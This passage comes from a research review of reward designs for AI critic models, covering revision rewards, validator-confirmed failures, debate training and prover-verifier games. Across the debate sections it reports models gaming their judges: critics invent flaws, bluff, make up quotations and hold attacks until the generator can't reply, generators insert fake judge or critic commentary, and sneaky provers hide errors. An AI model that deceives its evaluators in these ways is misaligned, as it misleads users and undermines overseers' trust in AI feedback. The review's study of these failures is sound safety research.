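The inequality above offers an explanation, though Xi and colleagues don't use it. Their generator solved 66% of the GSM8K test problems unaided, so a critic that discouraged changes would usually earn the reward. Under the third rule, the penalty for breaking a right answer is only 0.2, so the critic can break five times as many before criticism stops being worthwhile.

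The remedy has two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 point for the right verdict on the original answer and nothing for its advice. In the second, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1 R_{\text{verdict}}$$

where $R_{\text{refine}}$ is 1 if the revised answer is right, $R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 if the verdict on the original was right, and $\beta_1$ is a constant. The main text gives it as 0.2 and an appendix as 0.9. A penalty for drifting away from the first-stage critic also helps to preserve its judgement. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the 3-billion-parameter model gave these results:

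| Critic | Final answers right | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Revision reward, using CTRL's method | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Verdict reward only (first stage) | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The revision reward alone improved the answers but barely improved the verdicts. CTRL itself showed a similar pattern on CodeContests, where its verdicts' F1 score, averaged over passing and failing programs, was 68.6 after imitation and 69.1 after reinforcement learning. *RefCritic* (2025) also combines a reward for the verdict with one for a successful revision.

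With the combined reward, a critic that invents a flaw in a right answer loses $\beta_1$ if the flaw leads to a wrong verdict, even if the generator ignores it. But when the answer is wrong, the second term has the same gap as any other verdict reward, and the critic may gain another point if the generator happens to recover.

Xi and colleagues provide a rare check on how much this gap matters in practice. They took 600 critiques that had helped to turn a wrong answer into a right one and asked GPT-4o, which had the correct solutions, to assess them. It rated 96.2% as giving the right verdict on the original answer and 93.3% as high-quality. About 40 critiques therefore succeeded without being rated high-quality, and about 23 misjudged the answer they helped to correct. The gap exists but seems modest for maths problems, where vague or false advice seldom produces the right number. However,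 the critic was trained in both stages, so these figures don't show how often a critic trained on revisions alone succeeds with false claims.

### Rewarding a confirmed failure

*RLAC* tests the critic's claim directly. If the validator confirms the failure the critic proposed, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the generator gets 1 and the critic gets 0.

In one task, the generator writes short biographies. The critic must give the number of a sentence and state, in at most eight words, the false claim it makes. The validator first checks that the sentence makes this claim, because otherwise the critic could attribute a false statement to the generator and then refute it. It then looks the claim up in Wikipedia. The other task is programming, where the critic supplies an input but no expected output. The validator runs the generator's program and a reference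 solution on this input and compares the results. If the reference solution can't handle the input, the critic gets no reward.

Both models learn from pairs. The critic makes several separate guesses about each answer, and training raises the probability of a guess that the validator confirmed relative to one it rejected. For the generator, training raises the probability of an answer where the validator rejected the critic's guess relative to one where it confirmed the guess.

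In eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. FactTune-FS, which checks every fact, reached 86.7% but used 438,949 checks instead of 76,800. The average number of wrong facts fell from 12.0 to 3.0 while the number of correct ones rose from 22.5 to 24.3, so the biographies didn't improve simply by getting shorter. On programming, the average score across several benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6 after training on 2,000 problems. A method that ran a fixed set of tests on about 22,000 problems reached 55.9.

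These numbers describe the generator, and the critic's own precision was low. In the programming task, about 40% of its test inputs exposed a real error. By the end of training on biographies, the validator rejected about 60% of the errors the critic claimed. The 40% it accepted is still about twice what picking facts at random would achieve, since around 18% of the facts in the trained generator's biographies were wrong. The generator also kept improving, which left fewer errors to find. When the researchers stopped training the critic, the generator learned to avoid the errors the critic looked for, and the share of rejected claims reached 81%.

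False claims did little harm during this training because the validator filtered them out. A person using the same critic without a validator would have to separate the false claims from the true ones.

### One function under both rules

Take the version of `mean_rating` with the bug on line 6 and a corrected version that passes every test. Suppose the tests used for revisions include ratings equal to the minimum but no empty lists. If the critic reports the real bug, the generator fixes it. If the critic claims a division by zero, the generator rewrites the function. Assume this rewrite removes the bug from the first version 40% of the time and breaks the corrected version 5% of the time.

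To claim a confirmed failure, the critic must provide an input. For the real bug it can use the earlier example, the ratings 3, 4 and 5 with a minimum of 3. For the division by zero it would use an empty list. The result then depends on what the reference solution returns for an empty list:

| Version and claim | Average reward for revision | Confirmed failure, if the reference returns `None` | Confirmed failure, if the reference returns 0 |
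|---|---|---|---|
| Bug on line 6; real bug reported | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bug on line 6; division by zero claimed | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| Bug on line 6; nothing reported | 0 | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Corrected; division by zero claimed | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrected; nothing reported | 1 | Not allowed | Not allowed |

When the function is wrong, the revision rule rewards the invented flaw less than the real one but more than silence. When the function is right, the critic loses only 0.05 for reporting the invented flaw. It would lose nothing for advising the generator to rename `n`, as long as the generator did so correctly.

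Paying for a confirmed failure gives a cleaner result if the reference returns `None`. But the function's description doesn't specify what to return when no rating qualifies, and another programmer could reasonably have chosen 0. If the reference returns 0, the outputs differ and the critic earns the full reward, even for the corrected version. The claimed crash never happens. The validator compares only the outputs, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true or whether anyone required the function to return 0.

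### Confirmed but irrelevant

A test can confirm an objection that has no bearing on the task, as with the empty list. Researchers who train models to write tests for programs have the same problem. *Code-A1* (2026) rewards its test writer both for the share of its tests that are valid and for tests that expose more failures than earlier ones did. The test writer produces trivial tests if validity is weighted too heavily, and may produce invalid ones if it is weighted too lightly.

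*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) sets a stricter condition. A test counts only if the reference solution runs without error and produces the output that the test expects, while the program under attack fails. The test writer therefore has to predict the correct output, and an input that crashes both programs earns no reward. In the example above, a critic that predicted only a division by zero would probably not have predicted the reference's answer of 0, but it could learn to if reference solutions tended to return 0 for empty lists. Crashes and timeouts in the program under attack also count as successes, which makes sense if users need the program to be fast and robust. If they don't, the critic can earn reward with huge inputs that would never occur in practice.

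Another defence is to write down which inputs are allowed and check each test input against those limits. *CodeHacker* (2026) does this when it looks for weaknesses in programs submitted to competitions. Because the input checker may be too loose, the system first tries illegal inputs on it and patches it if it accepts any. Unlike competition problems, most ordinary functions, including `mean_rating`, don't state their limits precisely.

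### When the validator is wrong

A reference solution with its own bug can confirm an invented flaw or hide a real one. If the reference for `mean_rating` also used `>` on line 6, both programs would return the same wrong mean, and the critic would get 0 for finding the bug.

The dataset used by *RLAC* has no reference solutions, so *RLAC* generates them with a 7-billion-parameter model and keeps the ones that pass the dataset's tests. It reports a 99.7% pass rate, but a solution can pass every test and still be wrong on an input that the tests don't cover, and the critic is trained to find unusual inputs. Replacing these references with solutions written by GPT-4o changed the average score from 56.6 to 56.5. The gains are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one model, though both sets of references could share mistakes.

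In another experiment, the researchers replaced the validator's decisions about biographies with random ones. The generator ended with 60.7% of its facts correct, slightly below its starting 61.9%. This shows that the method depends on the validator, but a critic can't exploit random errors. If the validator confirmed half of all claims at random, no kind of claim would earn more than any other. A critic could, however, learn to exploit a reference solution that always mishandles empty lists.

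### When the critic has to guess

In *RLAC*, the critic gets a reward of 0 for a wrong guess, rather than a penalty. The prompts require it to produce exactly one error or one failing test each time, so it can't report that an answer is fine and has to invent a flaw when the answer is correct.

Subtracting a point for a wrong guess would not change which error the critic guesses. If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, its average reward is $p$ under the existing rule and $2p - 1$ with the penalty. Both are highest for the error the critic thinks is most likely. The training method also uses only the order of the rewards within a pair, which the penalty does not change.

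The critic would need both permission to report nothing and a penalty for wrong guesses. If reporting nothing scored 0 and a wrong guess scored -1, reporting a flaw would be worthwhile only when the critic was more than 50% confident in it, so it would stay silent about most answers it considered sound. Permission alone would have no effect, because under the existing rule a guess never scores lower than silence. At present, the critic also learns nothing from flawless answers, because the validator rejects all its guesses about them, leaving no confirmed guess to pair with a rejected one.

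Requiring the critic to guess is reasonable when training a generator. It keeps the critic searching even when errors are rare, and a false alarm uses up only one check. A developer who wants critiques for people to read would have to change both the prompt and the reward.

### Flaws that no test can confirm

Many real flaws don't change anything that a test measures. If the validator compares only the values that `mean_rating` returns, no input will reveal the leftover `print`. Such a test can't detect poor naming or misleading comments either. Other bugs are testable in principle but hard to trigger, such as an error that occurs only when two users save a file at the same moment.

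The biography validator can only check statements that the text makes, so a critic gets no reward for pointing out that a biography of a physicist leaves out her main discovery. The validator also depends on Wikipedia. The researchers applied the method to medical conditions too, and the share of correct facts rose from 90.9% to 95.5%, but they again drew their topics from Wikipedia. *RLAC* suggests that stories and scientific writing could come next. A story has no reference solution, and a program can't look up whether its ending is unconvincing.

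Xi and colleagues also tried their method on news summaries, for which they again had no test. They used a reward model to score each summary before and after revision. The average score rose from 19.69 to 20.81 with the trained critic and to 19.94 with an untrained one. But the same reward model had supplied the reward during training, so part of the increase may only reflect summaries that better fit how that model scores.

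## Paying for winning over a judge: critics in debate

No test can confirm that an argument has a gap or that a summary is misleading. In debate, a second model disputes such claims in front of a judge, and whichever model the judge favors gets the reward. A critic that invents a flaw should therefore lose whenever its opponent can show that the flaw isn't there. In recent experiments, training by debate produced better generators, but also critics that bluff, nitpick and exaggerate.

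### Why a false objection should lose

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the debate game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most truthful and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both models learn by playing against each other many times.

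A judge can settle a debate without being able to answer the original question. Suppose a critic claims that `mean_rating` crashes when no rating qualifies, and the generator replies that line 10 returns `None` when `n` is zero. The critic can now only dispute what line 10 does, which a judge who knows a little Python can check by reading that line. A larger program takes more rounds. If each reply narrows the dispute to a tenth of the remaining code, six replies narrow it from a million lines to one.

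Irving and colleagues support this with a result from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who checks a single argument can settle questions in the class NP, whose answers have short proofs. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle questions in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class.

The proposal rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. In the earlier arithmetic, a good opponent lowers $f$, the rate at which the checker accepts false claims. For that to happen, the generator must find the refutation and get a turn to present it, and the judge must understand it.

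### Arguments that neither side can refute

The main theoretical worry is that the generator may detect that an objection is false without being able to locate the error. Suppose a critic gives a hundred-step argument that a program will fail, and one step is false, but neither model can identify it. If the generator challenges a step at random, it has a 1% chance of picking the false one. Otherwise the judge examines a sound step and sides with the critic. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it may be easy to produce and practically impossible to refute.

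Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose a different game in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks one of these claims and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

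In the example, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being correct. A prover that can't locate the error can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. But these estimates don't establish a conclusion that depends on all hundred steps. If the errors were independent, the chance that every step holds would be only 37%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest player can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent. The proof assumes a kind of stability, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. It therefore doesn't cover true claims whose only supporting arguments are long and fragile. It also doesn't cover the experiments below, which used simpler games.

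### What a critic earns by conceding

Most of these experiments use proposer–critic debate, in which the generator proposes an answer, the critic criticises it, and the judge decides whether the answer is right. If the generator's reward is $r$, between 0 and 1, the critic's is $1-r$. The table uses made-up acceptance rates to show the critic's reward under this rule and, in the last column, under a rule that rewards the critic when the judge decides correctly.

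| Answer and critique | Judge accepts the answer | Critic's reward in debate | Critic's reward if paid for a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, critic concedes | 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Right answer, invented flaw | 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Wrong answer, critic concedes | 80% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wrong answer, invented flaw | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wrong answer, real flaw | 15% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

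Reporting a real flaw earns the most reward, so the critic has good reason to look for one. But when the answer is right, inventing a flaw earns five times as much as conceding, even though the judge still accepts the answer three times out of four. Because a failed invention carries no penalty, inventing a flaw earns more reward whenever it makes the judge even slightly less likely to accept the answer than conceding would.

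Under the rule in the last column, the critic does best by conceding when the answer is right. But this rule requires the developer to know which answers are right, and debate is meant for tasks where nobody knows. The critic isn't told to deceive anyone under either rule, whereas prover–verifier games include a "sneaky" prover whose job is to mislead.

### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the game at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human raters of RLHF. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both generator and critic, with a different prompt for each role, on competition-style maths problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model whose parameters stayed fixed. It could solve about 67% of the held-out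 problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

Each round had three steps:

1. The generator reasoned in private and then wrote a solution that ended in a final answer.
2. The critic read the solution, reasoned in private and wrote a critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and a longer critique lost reward in proportion to the excess.
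3. The judge read both and decided whether the final answer was right. The program sampled this decision eight times, so if six votes favoured the generator, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

In debate training, the researchers used the right answers only to measure results. They compared debate with training the generator on the judge's votes without a critic, and with training it on the right answers.

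Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It began to write comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of cases. The judge accepted one wrong solution to a counting problem that included a passage in which "Bob", the name the prompts give the critic, checks the argument and finds nothing wrong.

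With a real critic, this behaviour didn't develop, and accuracy stayed close to its peak. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with the judge alone. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and the judge alone.

A gain of two points is small, and Kenton and colleagues say that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating several solutions to one problem as independent. They consider the lasting accuracy more important. A developer who doesn't have the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training then. However, debate training used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions, so some of the delay in reward hacking may come from slower training.

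The judge also stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose decisions have no relation to the truth. Accuracy can understate a judge's decline. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 85% and an MCC of 0.58. A judge that accepts 74 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones still has an accuracy of 75%, but its MCC is 0.08.

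A steady MCC doesn't mean that the critic was truthful, because a judge that recognised every invented flaw would have a high MCC however many the critic invented.

### What the critic learned

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. About three quarters of the generator's answers were right by then, so the critic must have been objecting to many of them.

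Kenton and colleagues describe two main strategies that the critic used. It pointed out steps that the generator really had skipped or claims it hadn't justified, and these objections convinced the judge. It also complained about ambiguous wording in the problems, such as not saying whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These complaints sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. Even objections to real gaps could mislead the judge, because it was supposed to decide only whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a skipped step can still reach the right answer.

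A critic can gain reward from a nitpick that sways only a minority of the votes. If the nitpick has a 10% chance of swaying each of the eight votes, it wins at least one 57% of the time and brings an average reward of 0.1, while a concession brings no reward even if it convinces the judge.

After training, critics behaved the same way with either of two prompts. The default prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker", told it to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as a failure. The other told it to give the strongest possible evidence against the solution. Following the honest instructions would have lowered the critic's reward on every correct solution, so training removed that behaviour.

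Two of the published critiques show how similar true and false objections can sound. In the first, the generator had calculated a minimum by assuming that a certain sum could reach its lower bound. The critic objected that at this bound a cubic equation has only one real root, whereas the problem needs three. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed. In the second, the solution was right, but the critic accused the generator of contradicting itself over a special case. The judge checked the case and rejected the objection. Both critiques use the phrase "single, outcome-changing error", which comes from the prompt.

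### A weaker judge and a right of reply

In both examples the judge did a lot of checking. Kenton and colleagues also tried a judge that could do very little, by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words.

The critic then relied mostly on bluffing, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. Its valid objections were nearly always about copying mistakes.

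Letting the generator reply offset much of this. With the weakened judge, both the judge's reliability and the generator's accuracy held up best with a critique and a reply, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. With the reply, the generator became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and no reply. The judge's responses also focused more on the mathematics. A made-up quotation is a good target for a reply because even a weak judge can compare it with the original text.

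Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from a reply. That fits the explanation that a reply helps mainly when the judge can't catch false claims by itself.

The generator's replies weren't fully honest either, and it too began to use bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. Its prompt told it to argue as hard as it could against the critique, and it earned the same reward for the reply as for the solution, so it had a strong incentive to defend a wrong answer. The improvement therefore came from a debate in which both players exaggerated, and the researchers call the behaviour they learned in the later turns disappointing.

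### Why the critic needed a word limit

Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained in debate will hack the judge unless developers restrict the players. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the generator's accuracy collapsed. If the critic wins whatever the generator writes, right and wrong answers earn the same reward, so the generator can't learn from it.

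Brown-Cohen and Kenton also see the game's structure as favoring the critic, because the critic can adapt its critique to a solution it has already read, while the generator has to write a solution that will survive any critique.

Another finding helps explain how a critic could win almost everywhere. Kenton and colleagues found that the gap between performance on training problems and performance on new ones was much larger for models trained on right answers than for models trained on the judge's votes. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a critic that learns a successful bluff can reuse it on nearly any problem, without having to find a real flaw in each solution.

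Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced. At 150 words, the critic was already more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although the generator's accuracy remained stable. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error to a weaker judge, and a critic with room for only one or two objections can't list every flaw for a reader who wants to correct the answer.

A word limit gives the critic less room to make a false claim convincing, but it doesn't change the critic's reward for that claim. The researchers also tried allowing draws, which might have given the critic an alternative to attacking a correct answer. In preliminary runs, this did no better than training without a critic.

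### Critics rewarded with the right answers

A critic might object to right answers because it can't recognise them. Kenton and colleagues tested this by training critics on solutions from a fixed generator and calculating the critics' rewards from the right answers.

In the first experiment, the critic earned reward when its own verdict on the solution was correct, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. So the model could recognise many right answers, but debate did not reward it for calling them correct.

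In the second, the critic earned reward when the judge reached the correct decision, as in the last column of the table above. This critic had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones, and it improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its decision too rarely. They didn't examine these critiques in detail, so it isn't known whether the critic invented fewer flaws.

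The slow progress is discouraging because this rule is the obvious way to reward honesty. It also suggests that a judge can be hard to convince of true claims yet still susceptible to bluffs. However, the most blatant bluffing occurred with the weakened judge.

### A similar experiment in which the judge gave way

Another team trained generators and critics by debate at about the same time, and found that the critic did much more damage to the judge. The debaters were versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B and worked on the harder problems in MATH. One judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, and the other was the same Qwen model as the debaters. In one version of the debate, the critic responded once to the proposed solution. In the other, the generator then replied and the critic had a final turn.

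The generator's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the small judge, both versions of debate gave a final accuracy between those from training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers. But in the longer game with that judge, the judge became far less accurate after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

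The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, for example by calling one incomplete and inadequate as a proof. In the longer game, it also learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct, then attack it in its final turn, when the generator could no longer answer.

A generator can improve while its judge gets worse, because training compares rewards for different answers to the same question. Suppose harsh critiques lower the share of right answers that the judge accepts from 90% to 20%, and the share of wrong answers from 40% to 5%. If 70% of the answers are right, the judge's decisions go from 81% correct to 43%, which is worse than chance. But a right answer still earns four times as much as a wrong one on average, so training continues to favour right answers. The gap between the two acceptance rates (Youden's index, $J$) has dropped from 0.5 to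 0.15 but is still above zero. Meanwhile, the critic earns 0.8 on average for attacking a right answer.

The difficulty of the problems may help explain why one judge held up much better than the other. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve and judge most of its problems before training, and they think this is why the other team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to weaken it. An easy dataset would encourage a critic to invent flaws, because most answers are right and there are few real flaws to report. But most of the answers in Kenton and colleagues' own experiment were also right, and their critic stopped conceding too.

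Critique length is a more convincing explanation. A turn of 768 tokens is roughly 550 words, several times the longest limit that Kenton and colleagues used, and their own critic dominated the game when it had no length limit. The judge's ability probably matters too. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and the DeepMind critic also turned to crude bluffing when its judge was weakened.

The other team blames two rules of the game: the critic gains whenever it persuades the judge that a solution is wrong, and it speaks last. These rules explain why a critic would invent flaws, but not why the two results differ, since both rules also apply to the DeepMind game without a reply. The other team ran each version only once, so chance may also have played a part.

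### When a judge checks a claim

All these results depend on whether the judge checks an objection or accepts it without checking. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this without training any models. The critic could agree with the generator and received no reward for winning.

They compared debate with consultancy, in which the generator argues for its own answer and there is no critic. The tasks were programming problems and the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages its F1 for right answers and its F1 for wrong ones. They also reviewed the cases that the judge decided correctly, to see how often it had worked something out for itself:

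| Debaters and judge | Tasks | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
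| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges, although a simpler prompt cut the gain in the first row to 7.3 points. The changes in the last two rows could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues found that the critics in the first three pairs told right answers from wrong ones better than the judges did, and that these judges kept checking. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often once it had a critique to read, treating the critic's opinion as evidence to summarise.

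Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the study can't show which matters more. Five pairs is also a small sample, and the three pairs that benefited were the most capable.

Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the first three pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected hardly changed. When the critics erred, they mostly approved wrong answers and seldom invented flaws. The DeepMind critic also conceded often before it was trained. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that much of the false criticism in debate comes from rewarding the critic for winning.

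It could also explain why the two studies disagree about replies. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges reached the same decision with and without further rounds of argument in 94% to 99% of cases. A reply has little to correct when the critic is usually sincere. Kenton and colleagues found replies useful when a trained critic was bluffing to a judge that couldn't check its claims. Elasky and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to training.

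### Whether the critic has to be trained

If rewarding the critic for winning causes the trouble, a developer could leave the critic untrained. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested an approximation of this choice that takes little compute. For each of 28 problems involving programming, grid puzzles or formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. The researchers then selected the texts that did best with the judge, which imitates the effect of training but is much weaker.

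Selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone lowered accuracy on some tasks, because the judge preferred convincing wrong solutions. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy, but picking the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one made no clear difference. Adding a reply helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with formal proofs.

This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who report that critics with fixed parameters did no better than having no critic, and conclude that the critic must train alongside the generator. The amount of training may explain the difference. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions gives a generator little chance to adapt to its critic. Over thousands of updates, it can learn what a fixed critic misses, as happened in *RLAC* when the researchers stopped training the critic. Arcadia Alignment also says that a trained critic may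 become useful under stronger optimisation.

In one published example, a critique with false arithmetic completely convinced the judge that a solution was wrong. The problem asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network from its centre, and the generator had guessed a formula. A first critique reported that the formula seemed to fit several small cases but still called it wrong, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A second critique, the one with the false arithmetic, said that for a star with two arms of one step each, the right answer was 4 and the formula gave 6, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

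The right answer for that star is 5. The first step reaches one end and the second returns to the centre. From there, the walk needs three more steps on average, because half the time it goes back to the end it has already visited. The critic had therefore found an input that showed the formula was wrong, but its own calculation was wrong too. The judge had to answer in one word, without reasoning, so it had little chance of noticing the critic's mistake. An external validator like the one in *RLAC* would have confirmed the failure without relying on the critic's arithmetic.

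False claims can also damage a critic's credibility. These critics had no private reasoning, so they often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. The researchers think this made the judge doubt the real flaw too. A critic that reasons in private can drop its bad ideas before the judge sees them. That makes its critiques easier to believe, including any invented flaws that remain.

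### A better generator and an unreliable critic

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to accept a critic that lies. After training, they keep only the generator's first response. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who makes the strongest possible case whatever the facts. On this view, an invented flaw does harm only if it spoils the generator's training.

Kenton and colleagues tested how much dishonesty the generator's training could withstand. They used the weakened judge, told the generator to give wrong answers, and told the critic to push the judge towards the wrong decision. The generator learned to ignore its instructions and solve the problems. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept believing them, so the judge's decisions were less reliable than in ordinary debate, but the generator's peak accuracy was about the same.

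Debate can therefore improve a generator even while its critic games the judge, but accuracy collapsed when the critic's output had no length limit. All the training results come from maths problems with definite answers, where a judge can often check an objection by calculating. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to resist plausible false arguments about subjective questions.

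A developer who wants critiques for people to read needs the critic's claims to be true, and the generator's rising accuracy is very little evidence that they are. A critic that has learned never to concede will object to good answers as well as bad ones. People reading its critiques would be in the judge's position, but without eight votes to average and often without a reply from the generator.

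## Prover–verifier games: who is paid to mislead

In debate, neither player's reward depends on the right answer, so a critic gains from any objection the judge believes. Prover–verifier games use problems whose answers the developer knows. The prover generates an answer and argues for it, trying to convince a verifier. The verifier is usually a weaker model, and it earns reward for judging the answer correctly. Some provers earn reward for deceiving the verifier, but they do it by hiding real errors. Inventing flaws can still earn reward when most of the training answers are wrong, or when a developer adds a player whose job is to object.

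### A prover that always argues for "yes"

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier does best by giving a high probability to the correct answer, while the prover does best when the verifier favors "yes", whatever the truth. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

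In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the sign's coordinates, and the verifier learned to look there. When there was no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected the patch. Verifiers trained with provers that always cooperated were easy to deceive.

Anil and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on the order of play. The game works as intended if the verifier commits to a strategy before the prover does and before anyone sees the problem. If the prover commits first, it does best by sending messages that carry no information. If both commit at once, the verifier may end up ignoring the prover, and neither player can then do better by changing only its own strategy. When "no" is usually right, a verifier that ignores the prover does best by always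 leaning towards "no". Rejecting everything can therefore be stable even though the verifier is scored on whether it is right.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) adapted the game to school maths problems. They used one prover from the GPT-4 family, and the prompt assigned it either a helpful or a sneaky role. It was meant to convince the verifier with correct solutions when helpful and with wrong ones when sneaky. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power and scored each solution without writing a critique.

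Each round had two phases:

1. The researchers trained the verifier on solutions from the initial prover and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong. It learned to score right solutions above wrong ones to the same problem.
2. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning against this verifier, assigning the roles at random.

Both models started each round from their original parameters. Only the verifier's training data changed between rounds, as it came to include newer attempts to fool the verifier.

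The prover's reward depends on how far a solution's score is above the average for its group. The table shows what four solutions with made-up scores would earn in each role:

| Solution | Score relative to average | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Right | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A below-average score earns −1 in both roles, because this rule puts being convincing first. An alternative that put correctness first worked less well.

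Over the rounds, the sneaky prover's errors became subtler. One late solution calculates the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon of paint covers 400. Its only mistake is to give 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, which it rounds up to four gallons. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough.

The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training separate sneaky provers to attack them. After the initial round, none of the attacks beat verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps, though smaller verifiers remained vulnerable for longer.

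The researchers also gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as the rounds went on. In a smaller pilot, participants did worse on sneaky solutions from later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected the results.

Provers trained to write clearer solutions got fewer answers right. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that the helpful prover was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They avoid this loss by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite its solution in a form the verifier can check. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, compared with 22.3% for their own version of the older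 game. They didn't test whether people found the solutions easier to check.

### Hiding an error and inventing one

A sneaky prover asked to write `mean_rating` would try to get the verifier to accept a bad function by submitting the version with `>` on line 6 and explaining confidently that the line keeps every rating at or above the minimum. A critic that games its reward would falsely report a division by zero in the corrected version, and a reader who believed it would reject a good function. Training a verifier to resist the sneaky prover doesn't necessarily teach it to resist the critic.

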